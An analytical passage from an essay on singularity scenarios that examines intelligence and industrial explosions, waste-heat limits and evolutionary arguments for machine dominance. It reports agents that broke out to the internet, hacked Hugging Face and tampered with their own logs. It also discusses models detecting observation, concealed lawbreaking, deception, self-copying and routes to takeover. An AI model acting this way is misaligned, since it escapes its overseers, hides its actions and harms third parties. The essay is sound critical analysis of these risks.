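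These estimates are uncertain. The 90% intervals for *r* in the three fields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third is entirely above the threshold of 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes similar results from earlier work on computer vision, reinforcement learning and other fields, where the middle estimate of *r* was above 1, but not significantly.

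The estimated λ of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as many discoveries, although economists normally expect less than twice as many because researchers duplicate one another's work. The estimate probably includes the effect of some other input. Chan and colleagues identify computing power as the likely one, since it grew quickly over the same years and may account for some of the discoveries attributed to researchers. Lowering λ to 1 and keeping the ratio the same would still leave *p* at about 1.28, but if computing power accounts for many of those discoveries, the ratio is too high too.

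Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the research. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1. They set the first, the return to research effort, at about 1, because research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They put the second, the response of AI capability to more efficient software, at about 6.5. The third is how much research productivity rises when capability rises by one point on an index that combines many benchmarks. It would have to be about 15% for the product to reach 1. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, which makes the product about 0.6.

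On this estimate, the loop adds to progress but does not cause runaway growth. The margin is not large, though, since the product would already be at the threshold if the return to research were 1.7 instead of 1. The 9% has also been rising.

### Bottlenecks

A research process can only go as fast as the parts that nobody can speed up. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process goes only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this limit in its condition for an explosion. Research capacity grows at the slower of two rates, the growth rate of effective computing power and the rate at which the list of tasks that only humans can do gets shorter. If the last few of those tasks are hard to automate, even a large number of artificial researchers will spend most of their time waiting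 for people to do them.

Experiments may be a tighter limit, because AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. It is unclear whether clever researchers can make up for scarce chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted two economic models and got opposite answers. In the basic model, researchers and computing power can largely substitute for each other, so runaway growth is possible with a fixed stock of chips. In the other, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. Some results from very small experiments carry over to large AI models, which favours the basic model, but nobody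 has the data to settle the question.

Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. If a generation always takes at least three months, at most eight fit into two years, and eight finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. A true mathematical singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can save time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, but neither approach offers an obvious way to reduce the generation time to zero.

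Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts. AI might speed up work whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, until little room for improvement remains. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

These limits need not prevent large changes. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate takes about eight and a half doublings of software efficiency, a roughly 360-fold increase. A bottleneck would have to take effect before that point to rule out the acceleration.

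### Kurzweil's law and its critics

Kurzweil based his forecast on a different argument, his law of accelerating returns, which holds that each stage of evolution or technology supplies better tools for creating the next, so the stages get shorter. Any single technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but a new one replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Kurzweil argues that progress across the whole succession continues exponentially, and that the exponential rate itself increases.

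His best evidence is the price of computation, but a critic can accept all of it without accepting the conclusion. Walsh, adapting a remark of Vinge's, argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Thorstad similarly notes that the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of ability that has grown exponentially.

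The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete is now a good candidate. The research group METR measures it by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Chan and colleagues report that this length at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. This answers Thorstad's challenge, but it does not show that *p* is above 1. The computing power used to train AI has also been growing four- to fivefold a year, and exponential growth in input can produce exponential growth in output without any feedback.

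The physicist Theodore Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, challenges the long historical trend. Modis had listed 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, which Kurzweil then used as evidence for acceleration. Modis gives each milestone a complexity score equal to one divided by the time until the next, so closely spaced milestones score highly. He finds that an exponential curve and an S-shaped logistic curve fit the scores about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the latest one. Exponential growth would have brought five more milestones between 2009 and 2021, whereas the logistic curve puts the rate of change at its peak now and the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078.

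Modis counts no new milestone since the internet and concludes that the logistic curve is right. His count depends heavily on his judgement of what belongs on the list, and someone else might well add the AI systems of the 2020s. Even with that addition, the total would still be four short of what the exponential curve predicts. Modis's supporting argument is weaker. He reasons that complexity must fall as a closed system runs down, as it does when cream mixes fully into coffee, but he grants that his milestones describe an open system. The Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the Sun. His result is a good reason to distrust curves drawn through the whole of history, but it is little evidence about whether AI can speed up AI research.

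### AI research by AI in 2026

Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Chan and colleagues put the share at 1% in March and report that AI's share of the code the company approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

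The share of research work done by machines doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times faster. The steep rise in the share over six months matters more than its level, because the possible speedup grows increasingly quickly as the human share shrinks.

Decrypt reported in October 2026, however, that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the laboratory attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend result to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, Google DeepMind's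 Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

The two statements can both be true. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI helping to build its successors, and it can help a great deal while the pace of progress stays the same. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need increasing help from AI just to keep its index rising in a straight line. A steady trend is therefore consistent with a feedback loop that is only strong enough to offset the growing difficulty, but not with one that has already produced runaway growth.

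### Vopson's information catastrophe

One can also measure growth in information by volume. In *The information catastrophe*, the physicist Melvin Vopson (2020) starts from roughly 10²¹ bits of digital data produced each year and assumes that production grows by 20% annually. He calculates that after about 350 years the number of bits would exceed the number of atoms in the Earth, about 10⁵⁰. The power needed to produce the bits would become unmanageable some decades earlier.

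The result depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. If production grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 3,400 years to reach the same point. No industry has kept up 20% growth for centuries, and the physics that Vopson uses suggests that data production could not either. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which he treats as the minimum energy needed to produce one. At that minimum, producing 10⁵⁰ bits a year would take around 10²² watts, some 50,000 times the sunlight that reaches the planet, so growth would have to stop long before the number of bits rivalled the number of atoms on Earth.

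Vopson adds that after about 500 years digital information would make up half of the Earth's mass. This estimate relies on his own conjecture that a stored bit has mass, which is not established physics. Growth in data also does not imply growth in intelligence, since a billion copies of the same film would add bits without making any machine more capable.

### Exceeding people and replacing them

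Even if *p* stayed above 1 for some years, and machines came to exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice, people would not yet have lost anything. They would lose something only if the machines also had abilities relevant to power, a chance to use them, and some reason to do so.

The abilities might not all arrive together. Chalmers lists the capacities to take over the world, do philosophy and be happy, and leaves open which of these would grow along with skill at designing AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which systems rapidly get better at improving algorithms but improve slowly at most other work because they lack data to learn from. In biology, for instance, a system may have to wait for cells to grow. Machines could be far beyond any human in mathematics and programming while still needing people for much of the work in a laboratory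 or a mine.

People might build systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own. Chalmers doubts that people would build only such systems for long, since somebody would eventually build machines that act for themselves. The outcome would then depend on those machines' values, whether their makers chose them or competition among machines selected them.

Runaway growth would make machines harder to control, because fewer people would take part in the research or understand it well enough to notice a fault. But control can also fail without runaway growth. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents computer-security tests to complete separately. The agents, which were nowhere near superintelligent, set up a message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records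 of their actions. It is also possible that machines far more intelligent than humans would stay under control.

Using up the resources people live on would also require an industrial explosion, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines as a rapid and sustained increase in the rate at which industry expands.

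## Runaway growth of energy use and industry: the energetic singularity

Factories already make the parts for other factories, but they cannot multiply on their own. Each new factory needs people to build, run and repair it, and factories cannot produce those workers. If AI-controlled robots did all of that work, a group of mines, power stations and factories could build a second group like itself, and the two groups could build two more.

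Such an industry would use more energy with each round of growth. Even if it grew only exponentially, with a constant doubling time, twelve doublings would make it about four thousand times as large.

### From directed workers to nanotechnology

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. They expect an industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and to be slower at first. Once developers have trained a capable AI system, they can run millions of copies at once, but millions of robots would take years to build.

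In the stage of AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work, but AI systems monitor them through cameras and other sensors and tell them how to do it better. Davidson and Hadshar guess that more productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and former office workers taking manual jobs would double it again. Multiplied together, these give a twelvefold gain, which they round to tenfold. This gain would happen only once, because people can work only so fast. The tripling is the least certain of these estimates because it comes from the gap between top and average firms, and top firms may owe part of their lead to better equipment or locations, which AI advice would not supply.

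Autonomous robot factories follow once robots can do every manual job better than people. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would then double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. One of their estimates starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half as much as its buildings and machines. If it produced only new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years, and they think superhuman management could shorten this by a factor of two to four. The other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Having to build new factories for the robots would stretch the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheaper machine labour might bring it back to a year or less. The note is not quite consistent about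 the result, since it also gives it as "a few years".

The pace could then pick up, because industries usually get cheaper as they produce more. In the economy as a whole, production has had to double about three times for costs to halve. If robots followed that pattern, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three half a year each, the three after that a quarter of a year each, and so on:

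3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into six years. Mathematically, this is an energetic singularity, but physics rules it out, as it does Chalmers's speed explosion.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast industry could ultimately grow. Small things reproduce faster than large ones, so they expect industry to move to ever smaller machines and end with nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things to order. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from this that machines could eventually double in days or weeks. But rats grow on food that other organisms have made. They do not mine ore or refine silicon, so they are weak evidence about machines that would have to reproduce a whole industrial economy.

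According to the note, energy will probably run short before raw materials do. Five percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, or some 12,000 for every living person, if each robot needed 100 watts, as a human body does.

### Binder's fastest growth rate

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, replaces these rough comparisons with government statistics. He assumes AI can do all the work people do at a competitive price, and that technology otherwise stays the same. His main data are US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the ore that goes into steel and the steel that goes into cranes. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

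John von Neumann, whose remark to Ulam brought the word "singularity" into technology, also worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. Suppose that people consume nothing and all output goes back into production. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, which sets out Binder's calculation in full, then divides the output of every industry among three uses. In simplified notation:

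*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* is the list of outputs, *Ax* is the materials and services that industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment they need to grow at rate *g*. Only one value of *g* lets every industry have a positive output, and it is the fastest rate the economy can sustain.

The equation is easy to solve for a single industry. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of equipment, leaving 40 cents for expansion. If producing a dollar a year requires 80 cents' worth of equipment, then *g* = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 per year, and the industry doubles in about 1.4 years.

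Binder solves the equation for 398 industries. The economy's doubling time, in years, gets longer as he adds more of the costs of real life:

| Each row adds to the ones above | Plants work their present hours | Plants run around the clock, stopping for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel get dearer | 1.4 | 1.0 |
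| Building and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Building robots hardly slows the growth because they pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that does the work of someone paid $30 an hour, day and night, earns back its price in six weeks. In the fastest-growing economy, robot-making takes up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction's share rises from 4.7% to 19.5%, and machinery's from 1.1% to 17.1%.

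Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow this fast immediately. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models the shift toward making machinery and finds that energy supply is the slowest of the essential industries to expand. If half of all output goes into investment and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles after 4.3 years, and again 2.3 years after that.

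These results are good evidence that a shortage of equipment would not hold growth to its present few per cent a year if machines did all the work, but they are not evidence that machines will do so. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. Vasco Grilo shared the interview on a forum and commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder is candid about this gap, and wrote in August 2026 that his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

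### Growth that needs ever faster innovation

Binder's economy grows exponentially. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, ask what growth faster than exponential would do to a whole civilisation. They start from research on cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that a city twice as large has more than twice the wealth, patents, crime and disease. Bettencourt's team described the growth of a city with the equation

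d*N*/d*t* = (*Y*<sub>0</sub>/*E*)*N*<sup>β</sup> − (*R*/*E*)*N*

*N* is the population, *Y*<sub>0</sub> sets the scale of the resources available to it, *R* is the resources needed to maintain one person, and *E* is the resources needed to add one. Here β plays the same role as *p* in the growth equation for machine intelligence, and is unrelated to the β that describes the difficulty of finding ideas. It is about 1.2 for some features of modern cities. When β is above 1, a growing population and its demand for energy head towards infinity in a finite time.

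No supply of energy could meet that demand, so the city collapses unless an innovation changes the conditions of growth and starts a new cycle. The time until the next crisis is roughly proportional to 1/*N*<sup>β−1</sup>, where *N* is the population when the new cycle starts. With β at 1.2, a population ten times as large has only 63% as long to find its next innovation.

Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into one such city, and that exchanges between machines might push β higher still. Eventually the next innovation would be needed before anyone could produce it. They call the collapse that follows "asymptotic burnout". The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation sees where it is heading and chooses to put stability and well-being ahead of growth. They cite small-scale precedents, including the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals and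 the fall in the world's nuclear arsenal from more than 70,000 warheads to fewer than 14,000.

The paper adds that if β stays below 2, a civilisation could in theory meet every deadline for ever, because the shrinking intervals add up to an infinite time. This holds if the population at each restart is a fixed amount larger than at the last. If it is larger by a fixed factor, the intervals add up to a finite time for any β above 1. For example, if the population grows tenfold between restarts and β is 1.2, the total is about 2.7 times the first interval, so burnout may be harder to delay than the paper suggests.

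The hypothesis has little evidence behind it so far, as Wong and Bartlett acknowledge. On a faster-than-exponential path, the growth rate of energy use would be rising, but world energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025, slightly below the average of the previous decade (Razzouk, 2026, *Global 2025 power demand rose as EV, data centers grew, IEA says*). Self-reproducing machines could change that, because they could join the network far faster than people are born. But burnout would not mean that machines had replaced humanity if the machines' industry collapsed too.

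### The waste-heat limit

Heat sets a firmer limit, because almost all the energy people and machines use ends up as heat, whatever they use it for. Engineers can reduce waste heat but never eliminate it, and *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) treats it as roughly equal to energy consumption. The planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

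*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts humanity's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts, somewhat more than Oregon State University's figure of 16 terawatts. The paper's figures for sunlight imply that Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts, 6,000 times as much as humanity uses. Human energy use would match absorbed sunlight after about 12.6 doublings (2<sup>12.6</sup> ≈ 6,000). That would take less than 13 years at one doubling a year, or about 380 years at 2.3% annual growth (ln(6,000)/0.023). The slower rate means tenfold growth each century, the trend that Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* projects.

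The damage would begin much earlier. A body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, and Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. If waste heat equals a share *h* of absorbed sunlight, the new temperature is roughly

*T* = 288 × (1 + *h*)<sup>1/4</sup>

When waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight, *T* is 288.7 kelvin, a warming of 0.7 °C. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) calculates that present waste heat warms the planet by 0.012 °C. The 1% mark is 60 times present energy use, so scaling that figure in proportion also gives a warming of about 0.7 °C.

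| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use | Warming | Time at one doubling a year | Time at 2.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 terawatts | 0.7 °C | 6 years | 180 years |
| 10% | 12,000 terawatts | 7 °C | 9 years | 280 years |
| 100% | 120,000 terawatts | 54 °C | 13 years | 380 years |

The formula leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the true warming at 1% could well be at least twice as large, and it would add to the warming from greenhouse gases. At one doubling a year, growth from 1% to 10% would take little more than three years, and the heat would by then be catastrophic.

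All this applies only to energy sources that add heat to the planet, such as fossil fuels, nuclear reactors or power beamed down from space. As Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, solar panels and wind turbines redirect energy that Earth already receives. A machine industry that ran on sunlight would run short of land instead. If panels turn 20% of sunlight into electricity and the ground receives an average of 185 watts per square metre, 1,200 terawatts would require about 32 million square kilometres of panels, more than a fifth of Earth's land.

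### AI's heat and AI's electricity

Two papers from 2026 connect AI with planetary heat and give alarming dates. Nachtrieb and Smith define a "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100 °C. They find that the time to reach it, in years, is about 10 divided by the annual growth rate of energy demand, which gives 1,000 years at 1% growth and 67 years at 15%.

The date is too late as a limit on habitability because, as *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) notes, Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached boiling point. The paper's equations also start from about 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates into space. Starting from the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin would shorten the 67 years to about 62.

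But the larger error is in the opposite direction. The 15% is the recent growth rate of electricity demand from AI, and the 67-year figure comes from applying that rate to all the energy that humanity uses, including fuel for cars, ships and heating. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports a projection by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, so they now use about 500. World electricity use was 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centres account for a little under 2%. Averaged over the year, 500 terawatt-hours is 57 gigawatts, or 0.3% of humanity's total energy use. Even the amount projected for 2030 is about a millionth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

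If their power use kept growing by 15% a year from 57 gigawatts, data centres alone would reach the 1% mark in about 66 years and the Kelvin limit in about 106 years.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, give a much shorter countdown of 6.5 years. They calculate that warming the planet by a further 0.3 °C, to 1.5 °C above its earlier level, would take 1.42 × 10²³ joules, and divide this by the 2.19 × 10²² joules Earth gains each year. They treat 1.5 °C as a threshold for irreversible ecological collapse, which is open to dispute. The extra heat comes almost entirely from greenhouse gases, and Zhu and Zhu grant that AI's direct heat is a minor factor today. At 57 gigawatts, data centres release heat equal to about one part in 12,000 of the yearly gain. Closing them all would barely change the countdown, apart from the effect of cutting carbon dioxide from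 the power stations that supply them.

The AI industry itself is growing fast, though. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that 93 large AI sites tracked by the IEA grew from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in two years, faster than doubling every year. Shortages of grid connections, memory chips, power equipment and the advanced packaging that joins chips together are already slowing the wider industry. The IEA does not expect companies to build everything they have planned. People still build these sites, so their growth is not yet an example of machines reproducing themselves.

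On 14 September 2026, Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, published a warning that *'Runaway Industrialization' Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (Wright, 2026) quotes at length. Selsam says nobody can predict exactly what an unconstrained AI would do. But if its purpose is to solve very hard problems and manage massive engineering projects, he thinks a good guess is "runaway industrialization that makes the planet inhospitable to humans".

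The outcome is physically credible, since an industry that doubled every year on nuclear power would overheat the planet in about a decade. But the claim that an AI would choose to keep expanding is a conjecture about its goals, and it would take a separate argument to show why the AI would not stop to spare people. Selsam also warns that such conjectures are getting harder to test, because AI models can increasingly detect when researchers are watching them.

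### What could stop the growth

Companies build factories because they expect to sell what the factories make, and people want only so many goods. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output. That leaves room for an industrial explosion, but tenfold growth is only 3.3 doublings. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach 200 terawatts, and the waste heat would warm the planet by about a tenth of a degree.

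Ordinary human wants are therefore unlikely to make industry grow until its heat is dangerous. Military rivalry might, because if economies doubled every year, a country two years ahead would have four times its rival's output. Machines with their own goals might too. The objection from demand is thus a stronger argument against the prediction of extinction than against the prediction of rapid growth.

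Governments could also forbid or slow the construction. Binder doubts they could stop it altogether, because any country that allowed it would soon be vastly richer and stronger than the rest, and he concludes that "someone would say yes". Wong and Bartlett give precedents in which countries did hold back together, but those cases were easier. Whaling, for example, was already in decline when most countries agreed to stop. But mines, power stations and robot factories are large and hard to hide, so inspectors would find them more easily than a forbidden computer program. Binder's argument shows that restraint would have to be nearly worldwide, which is difficult but not impossible.

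Materials are less of an obstacle than they seem, because mining makes up only about 1% of output and can become much more expensive without holding back the rest. In Binder's calculation, if all mining and drilling required five times as much equipment, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 per year, and the economy would still double in 1.4 years. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate, and switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs.

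Shortages of specific products are a better objection. A table of 398 industries averages over thousands of products, and a shortage of one type of chip or machine tool can delay everything that depends on it, as is happening now in the data-centre industry. The same applies to any jobs that machines cannot learn. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before running out of workers, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. If it had not, growth would slow at around 400 terawatts, a third of the way to the 1% mark.

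Moving industry into space would take its heat off the planet. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that collecting sunlight throughout the solar system could supply about a billion times as much energy as collecting it on Earth. Zhu and Zhu are more cautious because a vacuum insulates well, so orbiting data centres would need radiating fins several square kilometres in size to cool themselves. Each data centre would also have to spare Earth more heat than its launch released. In their second paper, they conclude that these requirements rule out orbit as a large-scale remedy.

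Cheaper rockets may prove them wrong, but moving industry to space would help people only if it happened before industry overheated the Earth's surface. Machines on Earth would have little reason to leave that early unless someone forced them to. Growth could not continue forever in space either. If energy use doubled every year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in 44 years.

Some writers think limited energy will stop a singularity before it can threaten anyone. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, predicted that the internet would need all of the world's electricity by about 2062, and concluded that the singularity was out of reach with existing technology. His figures start at 2% and rise by about two percentage points a year, which would have put the internet's share at about 26% by 2025. But data centres, which account for much of the internet's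 consumption, used under 2%. Computers became far more efficient, a possibility Lahoz-Beltra had allowed for.

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) claims more broadly that tightening thermodynamic limits prevent AI from setting off explosive growth at all. Efficiency gains do tend to encourage more use, as the paper says, so total consumption still rises. But energy use could grow sixtyfold before waste heat reached even 1% of absorbed sunlight, so heat limits how far an industrial explosion could go without preventing one from starting. The limit also protects people less than machines, because many electronic devices keep working at temperatures that would kill a person.

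Machines would need far less energy than that to take power from people. Binder notes that governments have always depended on citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this has helped keep rulers accountable. A government with automated industry and an automated army would need neither. Its citizens could lose their influence over it after two or three doublings, when the waste heat would still be too slight to feel.

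## Machines as the dominant organism: the arguments from selection and competition

Machine intelligence and machine industry could both grow quickly while still serving people. People would lose their dominant position only if something diverted the gains from them. Some writers think natural selection would do this, because machines that secure resources for themselves would outnumber machines that don't. Others think ordinary competition would be enough, because firms and governments would replace people with cheaper machines and then have less reason to look after people. Neither argument requires machines to dislike humans or plan a coup.

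### From Butler to Hendrycks

Samuel Butler made the evolutionary argument as early as June 1863, less than four years after the publication of *On the Origin of Species*. He was then farming sheep on a remote ranch, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, he treated the lever, the wedge and the screw as primitive ancestors of modern machinery. He predicted that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world", and that man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would depend on people to build, feed and mend them.

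Natural selection has no goal, and favours whatever leaves more copies of itself. Many early predictions of machine dominance assumed instead that evolution progresses towards ever greater intelligence, so machines had to be the next step. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, dismiss this view as outdated.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, put the argument on a firmer footing. Dan Hendrycks, of the research organisation the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin laid down for natural selection:

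1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Later individuals resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems seem to meet all three conditions, none of which requires genes. Companies build many different systems, base new ones on old code and data, and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks sees the same process in web browsers, where Internet Explorer died out and Microsoft built its successor on the technology behind Chrome.

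Hendrycks's next premise is that natural selection usually favours selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an individual's own traits at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because lions that do so leave more cubs of their own. These killings cause an estimated quarter of cub deaths. Hendrycks expects something similar among AI agents. An agent with the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second agent will on average achieve more for its owner, and more people will want one like it.

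Simple arithmetic shows how such a trait could spread. Suppose that one agent in a hundred will break the law when nobody is looking, and that in every generation users copy these agents 10% more often than honest ones. After *n* generations the ratio of lax agents to honest ones is

(1/99) × 1.1<sup>*n*</sup>

which reaches 1 after about 48 generations. If companies replaced their agents every month, that would take four years, and nobody would have to want the result. Hendrycks thinks AI generations might eventually last only minutes.

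He also argues from the history of AI that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its makers could inspect. Today's systems learn from data, and their makers often cannot explain what they do. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it is not yet evidence that AI systems are selfish, because an opaque system can still be obedient.

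### Livestock that might go feral

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Farm animals and pets meet the conditions too, yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. AI is domesticated by that test, because companies decide whether to build new models such as GPT-5.

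They also argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. AI development is much less Darwinian than the standard case, because companies borrow features from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers can redesign a whole system with some idea of what will happen.

Adding a breeder to the calculation shows how much this matters. If people find and scrap a share *d* of the lax agents in each generation, the ratio of lax to honest agents changes each time by a factor of

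1.1 × (1 − *d*)

Once *d* is above about 9%, the factor is below 1 and the trait slowly dies out. A breeder who catches one offender in ten will therefore eventually eliminate the trait, if the catch rate holds. The rate may fall, because users go on to copy the agents that inspectors miss, and those may be the best at hiding.

Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the objection is circular. They are right that natural selection would not then explain where the selfishness came from, but training might, and selection would still affect how far it spread. Domestication also does not make a system safe, as they acknowledge. A military that bred AI systems to be lethal would control their reproduction completely, just as breeders of fighting dogs do.

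Companies competing for customers may also breed AI carelessly. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that became much safer. Airlines win customers with their safety records, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. AI has far more uses than an aircraft, and engineers understand it less well, but breeders managed for centuries without any knowledge of genetics, although they did produce some poisonous potatoes.

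The comparison with airlines has another weakness. Passengers avoid unsafe airlines because they themselves would die in a crash. Someone who buys a ruthless AI agent may profit from it while it harms strangers, so customers' preferences would do little to keep such agents off the market. That leaves regulation and liability law, which Boudry and Friederich also count among the selection pressures.

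*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI is under selection to be useful, which makes it the opposite of dominant. On this view, the main danger is sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters people and confirms their unrealistic beliefs. Hendrycks predicts sycophancy too, but he thinks AI is selected partly for *appearing* useful, which would also favour deception.

In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned of "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomes the distinction but thinks the world is further from an ecosystem scenario than the three authors suggest.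 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can also go wrong, because testers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so.

Those experiments are relevant to the one point all these writers accept, that AI systems reproducing and competing without supervision would be dangerous. However, copying a program is only part of reproduction. The copies run on chips and electricity that belong to somebody, and selection cannot act on copies that are identical. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable test of when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

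Boudry and Friederich also argue that a superintelligence would be unlikely to leave its successors to blind selection when it could design them itself. That might prevent a Darwinian struggle among machines, but people would no longer be the ones breeding them.

### Growing shares

Competition can also shift resources between whole sectors. Suppose that machine-run activity starts with 1% of the world's resources and grows by 30% a year, while human-run activity starts with 99% and grows by 3%. The two are equal after *t* years, when

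1.30<sup>*t*</sup> = 99 × 1.03<sup>*t*</sup>

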